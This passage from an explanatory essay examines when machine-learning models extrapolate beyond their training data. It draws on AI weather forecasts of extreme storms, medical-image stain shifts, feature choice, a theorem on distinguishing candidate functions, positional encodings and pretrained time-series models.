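Training on strong cyclones from other regions helped, however. Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. The resulting networks predicted that Category 5 cyclones in that ocean would intensify, with many forecasts well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, they matched the networks trained on the full data. Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although many had pressures below 988 hectopascals and remained in all the training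 sets. These storms form by a different process and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

The same group found a similar transfer in a real forecast. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the training data had never exceeded 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain. When the researchers trained GraphCast further on data with the rain from those storms capped at 30 millimetres, its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30, though it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

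They conclude that GraphCast had learned from the distant storms rather than extrapolating from weaker rain near Dubai. That is plausible, but besides hiding the heavy storms, capping the rain paired their conditions with only 30 millimetres of rain. This would teach a model to predict too little rain regardless of how it had made its original forecast. Removing storms altogether, as in the cyclone experiment, is a cleaner test.

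Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at some place broke its record for that month, including more than 160,000 heat records. Three AI models that usually matched or beat the leading European physics-based model did worse than it on these records at nearly all forecast lengths. They underestimated the events, and their error grew almost linearly with the amount by which an event exceeded the old record. A soft cap on the forecasts near the old record would produce this pattern.

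Some of this error may instead arise because all three models give a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes. Such models often learn by minimizing squared error, which pulls forecasts toward the average outcome and so understates extremes even within the range of the training data. GraphCast, for instance, predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres of rain in five storms that brought 90 or more, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. The physics-based model's equations for the motion of air also apply to record-breaking weather, an advantage that more weather records alone would not provide.

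Newer AI models forecast cyclones much better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the best of them located cyclones more accurately than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it still underestimated their peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a global database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of a cyclone's path, strength and size are about as accurate as those the leading operational models make a day or more later. Neither study removed strong cyclones from the training data, so the results show how well a network can learn about rare storms when it has examples of them.

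### The same network with different features

Sun and colleagues suggest that GraphCast may represent similar storms in different places with similar internal values. The Dubai storm would then be geographically outside the training data but inside it in the network's representation. They call this speculation because nobody has yet examined the representation. Aguilar and colleagues studied the same idea in cases where the representation can be written down.

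In the earlier example of sin x, the features sin x and cos x placed the test inputs on a circle that the training inputs already covered, and the network's error fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. Without these features, the network's predictions levelled off because it used tanh units.

The effect also appears without training a new network. TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, takes the training examples as part of its input and keeps its weights fixed. Replacing the column of x values with columns for sin x and cos x cut its error on the same task from 226.2% to 0.1%.

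Good features are not enough if the new inputs still lie outside the old range. On a logarithmic scale, the earlier example of x² is a straight line, but the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs up to 2.30, so a model must still extend that line beyond its training data. Linear regression had an error of 3.2%, but a neural network with the same features had an error of 83.3%, and TabPFN 85.4%.

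Results on Kepler's law show the same pattern. On the more distant planets, a neural network had an error of 79.0% and a sparse regression method had an error of 2.1%, but only the regression had logarithmic features. With those features, the network's error was still 60.9%, so most of the improvement came from combining the right features with a model that extrapolates linearly. In a simulated chemical reaction, the right features reduced a network's error only from 24.4% to 16.9%, while linear regression on the same features was exact.

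Features can also help when nobody knows a formula for the answer. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognize tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth, whose laboratory stained tissue differently. Given one image with a tumour and one without, the network scored the tumour image higher 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% for images from the training hospitals. They then converted all the images to a common stain, using a physical model of how dye absorbs light, and trained the network again. The figure for the new hospital rose to 98%.

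Before the conversion, only 29% of the new hospital's images had average colours within the region that held 95% of the training images. Afterwards, 95% did. Standardizing each image's colours without any model of staining was simpler and worked just as well. The benefit came from removing the colour difference between hospitals, which assumes that the difference carried no information about tumours.

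In another task, a network trained on yeast DNA had to identify which stretches of other organisms' DNA code for proteins. With standard inputs, it did slightly worse than chance on the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. With features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter rhythm, it ranked a coding stretch above a non-coding one 75% of the time. These features transfer because the organisms share nearly the same genetic code, which biologists knew from other evidence.

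### How well data can separate two functions

If the right features make so much difference, it would help to choose them from the data. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can do this using only data from the training range. Suppose the true function is one of two known candidates, whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. Let there be n observations with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Then every test has a probability of at most

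$$\Phi\Big(\frac t2\Big),\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

of choosing correctly under at least one of the two candidates, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The limit applies to cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, as well as to any comparison of training errors.

We can prove this by treating the n responses as one point in n-dimensional space. Under each candidate, noise scatters this point around a centre given by that candidate's values at the inputs. When both candidates are equally likely, the best test is to pick the nearer centre. This fails only if the noise moves the point more than halfway towards the other centre, so the test is right with probability Φ(S/2σ), where S is the distance between the centres. The average of S² over random inputs is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) is an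 increasing, concave function of v, the average probability of being right is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ).

The straight line and the quadratic from the comparison of bias and variance predict 6.57 and 7.8 at dose 3. Between doses 0 and 1, however, their root-mean-square difference is only 0.015, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Patients | t | Highest guaranteed chance of choosing correctly |
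|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 14.9 | over 99.99% |

With 10,000 patients, the limit is so close to 100% that the theorem is no longer informative. If two functions agree exactly on the support, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for any number of patients, as in McCormick's coin toss.

The sine and its degree-9 polynomial are in between. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, telling them apart with 95% reliability would require at least 42,000 observations between −π and π. The experiment had no noise, so the theorem set no limit and cannot explain the network's large error. The training data were sufficient to reject the polynomial in favour of the sine, but the network's function class contained far more than those two functions.

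### Data from just past the boundary

A few observations beyond the training range can distinguish between candidate functions as well as many observations inside it. In the hospital example, the gap between the line and the quadratic widens quickly above dose 1, and its root-mean-square size between doses 1 and 1.5 is 0.11. Ten patients in that range would distinguish the two curves as reliably as about 530 patients at the old doses.

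Aguilar and colleagues give a rule for how wide such a strip should be. If the gap between two candidates grows by at least r per unit of distance beyond the boundary, then the root-mean-square gap in a strip of width √3ε/r is at least ε, the gap inside the boundary. For the line and the quadratic, r is 0.2, so extending the doses to about 1.13 would make each new patient as informative, on average, as an old one.

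They tested this by choosing among four sets of features for data from sin x: the sine and cosine, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and x alone. They fit a linear regression on each set. Choosing the regression with the smallest error on a strip just outside the training range picked the sine and cosine in all 300 trials. Cross-validation inside the training range picked them in 244 trials (81.3%) and one of the two sets of powers in the other 56.

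Aguilar and colleagues attribute these 56 mistakes to overfitting by the polynomials. The theorem does not explain them, because the noise was low enough for the theorem's limit to be close to 100%. One method also had data that the other lacked, so the comparison shows how useful those extra data can be, but not that boundary validation makes better use of the same data.

The experiment also favoured boundary data because the candidates diverge soon after the boundary. Suppose the drug's effect follows the quadratic up to dose 1.5 and then levels off. Data from patients given doses between 1 and 1.5 would lead the hospital to choose the quadratic, which would be wrong at dose 3. Boundary data extend the range of observed doses only slightly, so the hospital would face the same problem beyond dose 1.5 instead of beyond dose 1.

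Another of the paper's tools fits simple equations to the data and measures their error outside the training range. The error was usually much smaller for the right features than for the wrong ones. But this tool also needs data from outside the training range, because computing the error requires the true values there.

### Slightly wrong features

Aguilar and colleagues also tested features that were nearly right. The target was a function of two inputs that repeated every 2π in each. The training inputs covered one full period, and the test inputs covered the next. They multiplied each input by a chosen frequency and gave the network the sine and cosine of the result.

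| Frequency | Error in the training range | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| 1.25 | 0.206 | 0.575 |
| No periodic features | 0.012 | 0.554 |

The training data could reveal a frequency that was too high but not one that was too low. At a frequency of 1.10, one period of training inputs goes around the circle 1.1 times, so some inputs near the two ends have identical features but different target values, and the network cannot fit both. At 0.90, the inputs cover only nine tenths of the circle, so each has its own features and the network can fit them all. The error appears only in the next period, where most inputs have the same features as a training input about 1.11 periods earlier, instead of exactly one period earlier.

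Periodic features with a frequency 10% too high or too low still gave only about half the error of having no periodic features. But when the target was the product of the effects of four inputs, having correct features for only some of them increased the error. The error outside the training period was 0.353 with no periodic features, 0.503 with correct features for one input, 0.599 for two, 0.535 for three and 0.009 for all four. Predicting the target's average, without using the inputs at all, would have given 0.246, which is lower than the error with correct features for one, two or three inputs.

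A network needs enough data even when its features are exactly right. In a test with six inputs whose effects all interacted, such a network did worse than predicting the average after training on 729 examples, but explained 99% of the variation after training on 15,625. The researchers estimate that a network with n inputs needs at least about 4ⁿ examples.

### Inputs longer than those in training

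Networks that read sequences, such as text or DNA, have a similar problem when an input is longer than any in training, because its later positions are new. Aguilar and colleagues tested a transformer, the usual design for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and S4D. The correct labels were random but repeated with a fixed period, so the networks had to learn the label for each point in the cycle. With a period of 64, for example, they trained on sequences of 256 positions and then had to label another 128.

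The results depended on how the researchers encoded the positions. When they used a sine and cosine with exactly the right period, all three designs continued the pattern with an error rate of at most 0.2%. With the standard mixture of sines and cosines used in early transformers, or with a separate learned vector for each position, the networks made no errors on the positions they were trained on, but their error rates at new positions were between 96% and 99.5%. Guessing would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

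Learned position vectors fail for the same reason that networks trained from different random starts disagree. If no training sequence reaches position 300, the vector for that position has no effect on the training error, so training leaves it at its random starting value. The standard sines and cosines have definite values at position 300, but that combination of values did not occur in training. Encodings with a learnable period were able to represent the right answer, but training did not reliably find it.

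This is clear evidence that a network can perform perfectly on familiar lengths and still fail on longer ones, and that the right encoding can fix the problem in very different designs. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the tokens in the experiment were random and the label depended only on absolute position. The meaning of a word in a long text usually depends much more on the words around it than on its position, so a network that applies the same rule to neighbouring words everywhere may handle a longer text well. Similarly, the graph networks that Xu and colleagues tested succeeded on larger graphs because every node used the same rule.

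### Whether pretraining removes the problem

These failures might come from training small networks on narrow data, in which case a large model trained on enough varied data would have learned how functions usually continue. Good evidence supports part of this explanation. TimesFM, a model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without any special features, whereas the network trained only on the sine had an error of 155.9%. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai shows that broad data can also supply examples that a local record lacks.

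But Aguilar and colleagues also gave TimesFM data from the degree-9 polynomial, which differs from the sine by about 1% or less in the training range. TimesFM continued these data as a sine too. Its predictions were within 9.5% of the sine but missed the polynomial by 99.8%. Pretraining had made the sine the default continuation, and the small differences in the new data did not change that.

That default is sensible because real measurements follow waves much more often than degree-9 polynomials. A forecaster who used it would do well on average, as long as future series resembled those in the pretraining data. This guarantee comes from ranking functions by probability instead of ruling some out.

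Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 other drugs whose responses up to dose 1 looked just like this one's, and doctors gave all of them at doses up to 3. If 900 continued to rise and 100 levelled off, the hospital can estimate a 10% chance that the new drug levels off too. It could not have estimated this from the new drug's records alone. The estimate assumes that the new drug is like a random draw from the same population, which may not hold if it works by a new mechanism. And if doctors gave none of the 1,000 drugs at a dose above 3, predicting the response to a dose of 5 would again require an assumption about how the curves continue.

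A model can learn errors from pretraining as well as knowledge. Chalumeau and colleagues studied two weather models pretrained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the winds in cyclones. Developers had further trained both models on newer data with stronger winds, but the models still forecast cyclones close in strength to those in ERA5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that some further training is not always enough to replace what a model learned first.

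Large models may also learn physical laws or pharmacology from text, and this knowledge may lead to a better function class than a hospital would choose. The evidence for that class comes from the experiments on which the text is based. Developers can test whether such knowledge helps a model predict cases unlike its training examples by leaving all cases of one kind out of pretraining, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. This is expensive because each version of the model must be trained from scratch, and FourCastNet alone took 25 training runs of about a week each.
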